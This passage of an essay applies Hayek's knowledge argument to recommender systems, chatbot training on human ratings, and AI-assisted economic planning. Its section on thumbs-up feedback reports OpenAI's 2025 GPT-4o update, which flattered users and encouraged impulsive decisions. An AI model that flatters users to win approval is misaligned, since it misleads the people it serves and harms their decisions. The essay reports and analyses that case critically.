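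Fedorova and colleagues show why people might pretend to like an item for other people's benefit. Many recommenders simplify the table of users and items by keeping only the strongest patterns of taste. Suppose 90 people like only item A and 10 like only item B. A system that can keep just one pattern will keep the majority's, because this reproduces more of the table. It then predicts that the other ten like nothing, and will probably offer them A. If enough of the majority also pretend to like B, the second pattern becomes too strong to leave out.

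The researchers simulated such a campaign with records from Goodreads, a website where people list the books they have read. When 80% of the readers of popular books added one of ten niche books to their lists, along with older books by some of the same authors, the trained recommender served readers of the niche books better and lost very little accuracy overall. Here, dishonest records led to better recommendations than honest ones. But the campaign works only if its organisers already know whose tastes the system has missed, and rival groups could use the same method to promote whatever they liked.

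### Thumbs-up and flattery

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that chatbots' approval and disapproval buttons do not avoid the problem with clicks. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

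OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, the results of the usual automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company, which had no specific test for flattery, released it anyway.

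The problem lay in what users were asked and when. They rated an answer moments after reading it, when praise for a business plan feels good and nobody has yet lost money on the plan. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, so this wasn't simply a case of mistaking impulse for preference. Knowing more about the user's circumstances would not have helped much if the model had used that knowledge to flatter more precisely. Users also could not easily notice the problem from a single conversation, whereas the company could compare thousands.

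### Missing knowledge or the wrong target

A recommender system that serves users badly is trying to predict the wrong thing if even perfect predictions would leave them badly served. If perfect predictions would solve the problem, the system lacks knowledge.

By this test, the angry political tweets are mainly a problem with the target. A system that predicted every reply correctly would find even more posts that provoke replies. The same applies to the feed that is hard to stop watching and to the flattering chatbot. These failures don't support Hayek's argument, since giving the centre more local knowledge could make them worse.

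Niche titles are different because a recommender that could predict exactly who would enjoy an obscure documentary would recommend it to them. The problem is missing knowledge, as it is for the ten people who like item B. Those ten could at least tell the centre what they like, but a potential viewer of the documentary often lacks the knowledge too, because no one can report their response to a film they've never heard of. Leaving the choice to the viewer wouldn't reveal that response, but showing the film to a few people at random might.

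Platforms can change what they optimise for without giving up central control. They already ask some users how interested they are in a post, train models to predict everyone else's answers, and use the predictions in ranking. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* reports experiments in which ranking posts by approval from both sides of politics increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Ranking posts by how much they would improve the group's judgment made participants' factual beliefs more accurate than ranking by engagement did.

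A better target than engagement is usually harder to observe. Every visit produces clicks, but few users answer surveys, so the centre has to predict most people's answers from those few. The answers may also depend on facts it doesn't have. Whether someone regrets an hour of videos can depend on whether she had an exam the next morning. A system would need to know about the exam to spare her that regret, but not to increase engagement, because her visit lasts just as long either way.

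## Preferences that change or form after the record is made

Even with a better target, the centre learns from what people did earlier, and they may want something else by the time it acts. Their circumstances may have changed, they may have had no preference until they had to choose, or the system may have changed what they want.

### When circumstances change

Hayek claimed that economic problems arise only from change, but he qualified this by writing that nobody has to make a new plan as long as things continue as before, "or at least as they were expected to". A shop sells far more sun cream in July than in January, but anyone with a few years of sales figures can order it in time, and a central model can learn such patterns too. It is harder to plan for changes that nothing in the record gives a reason to expect.

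The items people interact with online can change greatly from one day to the next while the mix of broad categories stays almost the same. *SAGE-PAIR* (2026) compared a recommender's data for 27 and 28 May and found that only 29% of the items on the second day had also appeared on the first. On a measure where 0 means no difference, the two days differed by 0.38 for items and 0.0003 for categories. Hayek described a similar pattern, but here it had little effect on a model trained on earlier data. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks clicked items above unclicked ones, fell by only 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

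Small daily changes add up, however. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) compared each day's activity on a commercial platform with activity on a fixed reference day, and the difference kept growing. It would have levelled off if people had only varied around a stable pattern.

Engineers can respond by updating the user's recent history, which the model receives as an input, or the model's parameters, the numbers in which it stores what it has learned. If someone starts looking at prams, a model given that recent history can respond within minutes, because it has already learned from other people what usually follows. The parameters go out of date when what usually follows changes, for example because a new product has come out.

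An early measurement of the second kind of delay came from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five days of ad clicks from a public dataset, then replayed the next two days with updates at different intervals. The AUC was about 0.794 without updates, 0.797 with updates every five hours, and 0.798 with updates every hour or half-hour. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18% over periodic training, so the benefit varies a great deal between systems.

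Keeping users' histories up to date does not make up for a model's old parameters. In a more recent test of ad ranking, reported in *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) kept updating users' histories but left the model's parameters unchanged. The model's advantage over the existing system, which was about 0.8% in the main comparison, still shrank by roughly 0.05 percentage points a day over the few days they tested. The company now retrains the model daily on the last three days of clicks, but preparing the data, training the model and deploying it still takes one to two days.

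In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) at the Russian search company Yandex measured both kinds of delay. Using a five-day-old summary of the user's history reduced the system's gain in accuracy by 0.38 points, and using a six-month-old model reduced it by 3.40 points. They concluded that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries, but they were comparing five days with six months. If the losses grow evenly, an old summary reduces the gain about four times as much per day as an old model. This is closer to what Hayek would have expected, since facts about one person's situation go out of date faster than general knowledge of how people behave.

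The centre can learn much of the general drift in preferences from a small amount of new data. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) used ten years of music and podcast listening by about 10,000 people. The researchers trained a model on data up to the start of 2022 and compared ways of updating it every six months. Without updates, the model fell further and further behind one retrained on all the new data. Adding a random fifth of the new data recovered 38% of the lost accuracy after one year and 42% after three. A carefully chosen fifth recovered 72% and 78%. This suggests that many listeners' habits change in similar ways, for instance because of new releases.

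Faster updates help less when changes are sudden. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) followed a shopping platform's recommender hour by hour through a major sales promotion. A model that engineers kept retraining on new data became much less accurate when the promotion began, because its latest data came from before the promotion. The company presumably knew the date of the sale, but the earlier click data did not include that information.

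Some changes in readers' interests are easier to predict than to detect. For example, a preview of a football match loses its value at kick-off, before clicks on it fall. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a filter that estimates from an item's content how long it will attract readers, so the system does not have to wait for clicks to fall.

Distributing an update takes time too. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in data from ByteDance, more than a tenth of a model's largest tables could change within ten minutes. For tables of 200 terabytes, sending that tenth to the machines that serve users would take over 26 minutes on a common type of network. Hayek had similarly complained that new price lists from Lange's Board would reach managers late. Yu and colleagues'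 solution is a kind of decentralisation, in which the serving machines learn small corrections from the activity they handle.

Updating a model too quickly can also make it worse. *Trinity* (2026) deals with new users whose behaviour is so erratic that a day's data may push the model in the wrong direction. The engineers therefore install a new version only if it ranks items better than the old one and its predicted click rates remain about as accurate. Old patterns may also return, and a model that has lost what it learned last December will be slow to recommend Christmas songs. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, propose testing how quickly retrained models adapt and how much they retain.

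A system that takes a day to learn about a change misses the first day of a problem that lasts a week and all of a problem that lasts an evening. Shortening the delay helps only if the change leaves a trace before the system has to act. If the woman whose oven broke this morning searched for a repairman on the same platform, a fast system could use that search when she later asks for a recipe. But if the recipe request is her first action of the day, even a system that updates every second has no record of the broken oven.

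### When the preference forms during the choice

The woman already knew about her oven, so the centre could miss a fact that existed. But if she has to choose between two dishes she has never heard of, there may be no fact about which one she prefers until she makes up her mind.

Hayek's *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), a translation of his 1968 lecture, goes part of the way towards this idea. In 1945 he had written mostly about using knowledge that people already have, but in the lecture he described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He thought people had to discover through competition even which things are goods and how much they are worth. Prices show people where it is worth searching. Much of their skill lies in noticing opportunities, and they could not simply write this skill down for a government agency.

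Hayek compared competition to a sporting contest, which would be pointless if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He accepted that this makes his theory hard to test, since anyone who already knew all the facts, and so could check how many of them competition discovers, would not need competition. He relied instead on the general success of societies that use competition. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) objects that the consequences of innovation are also unpredictable, which makes its benefits less certain than Hayek's defence of markets suggests.

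A company that trains a chatbot also needs discovery, because its old comparisons can't include a kind of answer that nobody had yet thought of. But it can try new answers on some of its users and see how they react. Hayek's lecture is therefore a better argument against relying on a fixed record than against central learning. He could still reply that many competing companies would try a wider range of answers than one would.

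In the lecture, Hayek still allowed that a mind with full information could choose whatever outcome it liked. The American economist James Buchanan rejected this in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), a response to the common remark that a market looks like the work of an all-knowing designer. Economists who say this imply that a designer who knew everyone's utility function (how much each person values every possible outcome) could impose the result that the market would have produced. The market's only advantage would then be that nobody has to collect the information.

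Buchanan disagreed, arguing that people do not have complete utility functions before they choose. After they have made a series of choices, an economist can describe them as if they had been maximising such a function, but the function comes from the choices. Until people enter the market, even they do not know what they will choose. Buchanan concluded that it is "logically impossible" for the designer to know either, unless we deny that people have free will.

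This is a stronger claim than Hayek's, and it gives a reason for the logical impossibility Lavoie later asserted. If it is right, a bigger computer would not help, because the information the centre needs does not yet exist. But the fact that people don't know what they will choose does not show that nobody else could know. A man may sit down in a restaurant with no idea what he will order, while his wife correctly expects him to have the fish. She can predict this from a regularity in how he makes up his mind, even though he has not yet formed a preference. The proviso about free will does not rule out such predictions, since people can act freely and still be fairly regular.

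Buchanan also wanted economists to judge a market by the process of voluntary exchange, not by how closely its results match some independent ideal. On that view, ordering the fish for the man would leave out something important even if he would have ordered it himself.

Psychologists have studied the same idea in experiments, many of which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described people who choose one of two options but give the other a higher number when they rate them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% death rate, although the two mean the same thing. Slovic took such results to mean that people often construct their preferences when asked, using whatever considerations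 come to mind. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on several issues people's answers at one time were only weakly related to their later answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these distinctions to the annotator judgments that developers use to train chatbots. Some judgments express a stable preference, which a model can learn. Others express a partly formed preference, which gives developers some information about what the annotator cares about but may differ in another setting. A third group reflects no preference at all, and a fourth results from measurement errors, such as an annotator misreading the task.

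To see how often judgments are unstable, the researchers looked for cases where one person had rated almost the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the collection of people's own conversations with chatbots, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various requests are, 36% of 673 pairs did. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

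The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave clearly different ratings to the same question and answer. They attributed 57% to the person having no preference and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

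These percentages describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they do not show that most annotators lack preferences. They also depend on the researchers' assumptions that nobody has a real preference about a greeting and that a question about a celebrity raises considerations that can conflict. The inconsistency may also have simpler explanations. PRISM's participants rated several chatbots' answers to their opening question, so the same greeting could have looked good beside one set of answers and poor beside another.

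Unstable ratings can still change what a chatbot learns. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent annotators would reverse the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is not just random noise. But the scale may explain part of the difference. Someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who answers at random will average about 50, which is too low for clearly dangerous requests. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that leaving out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

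Hayek's argument does not apply where no preference exists, because there is no local knowledge for the centre to miss. A partly formed preference is different, since thinking about the actual choice may bring out considerations that an earlier question did not.

### Predicting choices that people have not yet made

Constructed preferences can still be predictable. Describing an operation by its survival rate affects people's choices consistently enough that psychologists can demonstrate the effect repeatedly. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a model can reasonably learn.

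Advertising data support this objection. People presumably do not decide which ads to click before they see them. Yet when Ovchinnikov and colleagues gave a model only users' histories up to two days earlier, it still improved the company's click predictions by 2.8 points. The full system, which also used recent events and the current context, improved them by 11.7 points. Past behaviour therefore predicts a good part of what people will choose, although much more becomes predictable close to the moment of choice.

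This answers Buchanan's claim that nobody can know a choice in advance, at least if a good estimate will do, but it does not determine what the centre should offer. Suppose 80% of patients accept an operation when they read about the survival rate, and 50% accept it when they read about the death rate. A model could predict both figures exactly, but neither would measure a preference that patients held before they read the description. A hospital that used the model would still have to decide which description to give, and its decision would change what 30% of its patients choose.

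### When the system changes what people want

A feed involves decisions like the hospital's many times a day, and their effects can last. In an experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, 4,965 users spent about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts in time order. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching to the algorithm separately from the effect of switching away from it.

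| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
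| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on all these questions, and ended up close to those who had used it all along. Switching the other way made no significant difference. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

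Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer by news organisations. Some people who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. These accounts also became part of their chronological feeds, and turning the algorithm off does not remove them. Those chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

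However, the experiment tested the two changes on different people. Those who switched to the algorithm had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. It is also unknown how long the shift lasts. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher in Madrid, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that it could grow or fade over a longer period.

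Some effects of a feed fade quickly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which increasing people's exposure to hostile political posts raised their anger by about five points while they used the feed, and reducing it lowered their anger by about as much. Neither change was detectable after the experiment. Turning an algorithm off may have effects that surveys of individuals don't detect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed makes political debate as a whole less segregated, because users divide their attention more evenly among the accounts they already follow.

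A platform's log does not distinguish the algorithm's influence from the user's own taste. When a user sees an activist's posts in the algorithmic feed and follows the account, the platform records only her choice. Of those who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. If the algorithm deterred nobody from following such an account, about a third of the followers among those who switched would not have followed one without it, although the margin of error is wide and the log does not show which followers these were.

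Showing posts at random corrects for uneven exposure but does not remove this influence. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, users' responses to random posts would accurately reflect opinions that the feed had already helped to change. To measure that change, a platform needs a comparison group that did not use the algorithm, which an ordinary log lacks.

A system that changes people's preferences does not necessarily harm them. Many people are grateful for music they would never have looked for, and Hayek's prices also direct attention to some things and away from others. The chronological feed influences users too, so the experiment cannot show which opinions are really their own. Even if a model could perfectly predict what people on either feed would go on to like, the company would still have no reason to prefer one feed to the other. Asking users at the end of the seven weeks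 would not settle which feed is better, because each group would answer with opinions its own feed had helped to form.

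## The calculation debate in the age of machine learning

Platforms that predict what millions of people will click have also revived the old socialist hope for central planning. Supporters argue that if a company can forecast demand for films or soap, a public body might forecast demand for everything and plan production to match. Opponents reply that this would fail however good the forecasts became, because much of the data is created only when people trade. The dispute is mainly about how to run industries, so only part of it bears on systems that learn what people want.

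### Planning by computer

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell published the most detailed modern scheme in 1993 as a reply to Lavoie. Boettke and colleagues, who oppose it, explain that planners would count costs in hours of labour. Workers would receive certificates for the hours they worked and spend them on consumer goods. Planners would use these purchases to decide what to produce, and a computer would find the methods that used the least labour. Cockshott and Cottrell expected mistakes, but no worse than those entrepreneurs make.

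The computer would work from a table of what each industry uses. Suppose a unit of electricity takes half a unit of coal, a unit of coal takes a fifth of a unit of electricity, and households want 90 units of electricity. Power stations then have to generate 100 units, 90 for households and 10 for the mines, which have to dig 50 units of coal. The same table gives the labour in each good. If power stations need 1.5 hours of work per unit and mines need 0.6, a unit of electricity takes 2 hours, including the work that went into the coal.

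In general, if *A* is the table, *d* is what households want and *x* is total output, the planners have to solve *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Solving it is no longer difficult. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved a randomly generated system of 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second. But someone still has to find the numbers that go into *A* and *d*.

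Megger's (2025) critical survey, *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems*, describes later proposals to update the table continuously and forecast demand with machine learning. Spyridon Samothrakis, who made one such proposal in 2021, argued that most people share the same top priorities, such as food, shelter and health, and that consumption patterns change fairly slowly. Boettke and colleagues answer that people who all want shelter still want different homes. Some would give up floor space for a garden, or a dishwasher for more cupboards. The goods also change, as when smartphones replaced landlines.

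Netflix's recommendations support both sides of this exchange. They work much better than offering everyone the most popular titles, so shared priorities explain only part of what people watch. But a central system produces them and has learned much of the variety that Boettke and colleagues emphasise.

Other socialists rely less on forecasting. Megger places the writer Evgeny Morozov among those who want to use digital technology mainly to improve incentives and communication. People could then coordinate through feedback other than prices, without anyone computing a complete plan. The economists Fikret Adaman and Pat Devine would have a network of democratic meetings decide what to produce. Boettke and colleagues object that meetings take time and that people cannot put inarticulate knowledge into words at a meeting any more than in a report to a planner.

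### Data that trade produces

Megger is sceptical of planning but concedes that Mises overstated the importance of a common unit of account. An algorithm doesn't need to convert goods into money or hours to work out which combinations of them a country could produce, though a common unit makes the calculation easier.

Boettke and colleagues still think labour hours would mislead the planners. The labour needed for one more loaf depends on how many loaves the bakeries are already making, which depends on how many people want to buy. The planners would therefore have two figures for each good, the hours it takes to make and the hours people will give for it, which might not match. This seems less damaging than they suggest. If people offered three hours for something that took two, the planners could make more of it. In Lange's scheme, the Board similarly raised the price of a good in shortage,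 and managers responded by producing more.

Their stronger objection concerns where data come from. In a 1982 essay, Hayek distinguished two meanings of "data". The word can mean facts that an economist assumes to exist without knowing them, or facts that the economist assumes particular people know and will act on. It is a mistake to move from the first meaning to the second without explaining how anyone would learn the facts. The vector *d* in the planning equation is easy to write down in the first sense, without knowing its values.

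Suppose nobody knows whether a town would support a bakery that opens at midnight. No survey or sales record includes this demand, because nobody has sold bread there at that hour. Someone has to think of the idea, open the shop and see if it makes a profit. Boettke and colleagues describe entrepreneurs as people who propose hypotheses that customers test. They argue that a planner might find good values for an unchanging economy, but could not rationally decide what to do in a genuinely new situation from past experience alone.

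A planning office could also open a bakery at midnight. Boettke and colleagues would reply that somebody first has to notice the opportunity, which takes skill at recognizing something one could not have described beforehand. Under planning, fewer people can act on what they notice. If artificial intelligence improves this skill, competing firms will benefit as well, so they expect the firms together always to use more knowledge than the planner. "Always" is too strong, since a planner can combine information that rivals keep from each other. But the argument shows that giving the planner better software is not enough if everyone else gets it too.

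The argument that computers cannot use tacit knowledge because people cannot put it into words is less convincing. An AI assistant for customer support agents learned from saved chats what good agents could not easily write in a manual.

Megger goes further and argues that the economic problem is not computational at all. Whether a computer on a shelf is a consumer good or a tool of production depends on the purpose someone has for it, and people cannot always state their purposes. Megger also draws on the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that conscious judgment involves something no algorithm can reproduce. If so, the economy that results from people's judgments does not follow an algorithm either.

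Even if Penrose is right, which is far from certain, a planner could still predict what most people do. A shop can forecast how many computers it will sell without knowing what each buyer means to do with one. Megger's argument is better suited to cases where a person's purpose changes which choice is good. Someone who buys a laptop to edit films needs different advice from someone who wants to write letters, and the purchase record may not distinguish them.

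### What Walmart shows

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argued in a 2019 book that large-scale planning already exists inside companies such as Walmart, which are bigger than many countries' economies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart does it. In 1987 the company began linking its shops by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, where staff could see sales of each item as they happened. By 1991 a computer system was generating each shop's orders automatically. Managers at headquarters, not in the shops, decided which goods each shop would stock and how many.

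Economists discussed planning inside firms long before Walmart existed. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using prices has costs, because someone has to find a supplier and agree a contract for every task. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside. Boettke and colleagues cite a recent extension of this argument by Ennio Piano and Louis Rouanet, who argue that a manager can compare the two costs only if outside prices exist, so a single firm that owned everything could not tell that it had grown too large.

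Walmart plans using prices set outside the company. Its buyers can see what several manufacturers charge for soap, it has to offer wages that people will accept, and its customers can go to another shop. Its success therefore shows that planning can work on a very large scale when there are outside prices, but doesn't show that it would work without them. That success is also evidence against one part of Hayek's case. If shop managers had known important things about their customers that the sales data lacked, taking stocking decisions away from them should have been expensive, yet Walmart prospered.

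Recommender systems have fewer outside prices to guide them than Walmart does. Netflix charges a monthly fee rather than a price per film, so it chooses what to show each subscriber without knowing what they would pay for each title. If someone cancels, Netflix learns that the whole service was no longer worth the fee, but not which recommendations were bad. A free feed doesn't have even a subscription fee to learn from. Competition puts some pressure on platforms to serve users well, but it provides much less specific information than the price of a product such as soap.

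### Central knowledge inside a market

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu suggested that artificial intelligence may have changed what the dispute is about. He called the idea of using AI to plan an economy only a superficial critique of Hayek, and said that such planning would, among other problems, concentrate power. He gave the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, arguing that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

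Acemoglu thought Hayek faced a deeper challenge from private companies. Hayek assumed that markets keep the use of information decentralised, but companies such as Google and Microsoft make money by collecting it in one place, and much of humanity might soon get its information from the same model. Acemoglu still wanted decentralisation, but he thought it might now require regulation, which people have often cited Hayek to oppose.

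Brynjolfsson and Hitzig study the same possibility with a formal model of who should own what. A franchise, for example, might have a headquarters and two managers who each run a café. Contracts can't cover every eventuality, so each party decides how much effort to put in and they divide the profits afterwards. Ownership matters because it determines what a manager could earn if the others withdrew.

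The model divides the profits by the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what they add when the parties join the business in a random order. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters adds only what she could earn alone. This happens in half of the possible orders. In a sixth of them she joins when only headquarters is there, and in a third she arrives last and completes the business.

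Let *v* be the extra profit from a little more effort when the manager works with headquarters and only her own café. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies this gain by λ, but she could earn nothing alone. If she owns her café, she could still get a fraction α of the gain alone. Her reward for effort when she arrives last is the same in both cases. The rest is λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if she owns hers, so central ownership gives her more reason to work hard when

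λ > 1 + 3α

If she could get a fifth of the gain alone, coordination would have to increase it by more than 60%. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even if coordination helps less than this.

Now suppose each café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager has. When headquarters and one manager work together, owning the second café does not help them, because they lack the second manager's knowledge. The factor λ drops out of that part of the calculation, so headquarters has the same reason to work hard whoever owns the cafés. Ownership then affects only the managers' effort, so in the model local ownership is better when knowledge cannot be transferred.

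Artificial intelligence affects the result in two ways. First, if it can turn the managers' knowledge into data that headquarters can use, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. That makes central ownership possible without guaranteeing that it is better. Secondly, it lets headquarters deal with more cafés at once. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

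λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten would need coordination to multiply the gains from effort by about 12. If it can handle all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that coordination multiplies the gains by the same factor however many cafés it involves, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption.

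### Predictions and early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to predict larger firms, industries dominated by fewer companies, and local managers with less freedom to decide. They find some support for all of these predictions, though most of the evidence concerns older information technology. In the 1980s, headquarters at the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers have increased their share of sales from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees accounted for more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

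*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) links investment in information technology to the growth of large firms. Sales grew more than employment, and the technology helped large firms most, because they could copy their way of working to more places. This copying would explain the growth even if headquarters had learned nothing about local customers. The rise of large retailers is therefore weak evidence that local knowledge now reaches the centre. Mrs. Fields is better evidence, because its headquarters took over local decisions.

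Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people still have some advantages over machines, for example in rare situations, and that models predict less well when someone's preferences are very unusual. In the slides for a talk on their work, they answer that such limits conflict with the premise of the workshop, which was about transformative AI. They define this as AI that can do all the cognitive work people can.

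This reply is fair about skill but not about information. A brilliant assistant who has just arrived in a town doesn't know that the bridge closed this morning. In the model, local knowledge is a single asset that either can or cannot move to headquarters. In practice, sales records may contain what a manager knows about regular customers but nothing about a street party planned for tonight.

### When the tacit knowledge is at headquarters

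In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI could instead move decisions away from headquarters. In a franchise, central staff hold much of the tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while a manual covers many of the local decisions. If AI gives a café owner the forecasting and stock control that once required a head office, she may no longer need the franchise.

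Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it at developing new ideas. He also points to online platforms such as Shopify, which provide payments and logistics for millions of small sellers but leave business decisions to them. All this depends on wide access to good AI. Goldfarb thinks access will probably be wide, because generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, though competition and regulation will affect it. He doesn't assume the results would be good, since criminals would also gain new abilities.

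Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had already acknowledged that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but they expect central ownership to prevail where coordination is very important. They also cite tests in which a single AI agent did better than several working together. Those tests concern how to divide a task among programs, so they provide little evidence on whether a café owner with a good model would make better decisions than a distant office with the same model.

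Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm can support sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. The caution is justified, because even the headquarters that owns every café in the model is one company in a market.

### A planner who sees demand through noise

Fernández Salguero compared planning and markets in a simulated economy with 150 industries and 140 firms. Demand already exists in the simulation, but the planner sees it with random errors, which averaged about 3% in one check. The planner knows what each industry uses, solves the planning equation and puts essential goods first. In the simulated market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A second version of the market has smoother price changes and some extra supply. The simulation scores each system on eleven kinds of failure, including shortages, inequality and corruption, and combines the scores using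 many different sets of weights.

| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Market | Second market |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten simulated economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 more, with a wider range of shocks | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner had the lowest average loss in all of these economies. Fernández Salguero does not conclude that planning is better, and gives several reasons why the comparison favours the planner. The program assigns firms to industries at random, so in a typical run about 40% of industries have no firm and none can move in, while the planner sets a target for every industry. The program also fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, and it compares total output with what households want. In the electricity example, this would count the 10 units that the mines use as if households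 could have them.

We learn even less from the study about Hayek's problem. Besides the noisy demand figures, the planner receives a noisy regional summary of local information, which Fernández Salguero points out is the very kind of knowledge Hayek thought would be hard to bring together. Noise is also a mild form of ignorance, because more measurements can reduce it. They will help if the planner estimates demand for bread at 103 loaves when it is really 100, but not with the midnight bakery, for which there is no figure to measure.

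In a separate test, people exaggerated their needs and the planner penalised reports that differed too much from an audit. The penalties made lying unprofitable on average, but only because the audit gave the planner an independent estimate of what each person needed. The planner could not use this method for preferences that no auditor can check, such as how much someone minds a noisy neighbour or enjoys a film.

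### An aggregator that learns from its own readers

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem that planners using traditional statistics hardly had. A language model learns from what people write, people read its answers, and later versions learn from what those people write next.

In the model, everyone wants to know one number, such as the chance of a flood. Each person starts with an independent estimate, and the best collective answer is the average of these estimates. People then repeatedly revise their beliefs towards those of the people they listen to. An AI aggregator takes a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs, and people give its output some weight in their next revision. In each round, the aggregator's new output is ρ times its old output plus (1 − ρ) times the latest weighted average, so it updates faster when ρ is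 small.

People listen mostly to their own group, which gives a majority too much influence even without the aggregator. Suppose the majority makes up two-thirds of the population, and everyone is four times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. The majority's estimates then determine 75% of the final belief instead of 67%. If there is also an aggregator with ρ at 0.5, and everyone gives it a weight of one-fifth, the paper's formula puts the majority's share at 81% when the majority's beliefs get 90% of the weight in training. When the aggregator weights the groups by their size, the share is 71%, which is closer to the 67% it should be.

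A central aggregator can therefore improve what people learn. But its developers will not know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would help across a range of cases. They proved that some weights help in every case if the aggregator updates slowly enough, but that above a threshold speed practically none do, because the aggregator keeps learning from beliefs it has just distorted. This standard is demanding because the range includes extremely divided societies. When one group is twice the size of the other, it includes some where people are over forty times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups.

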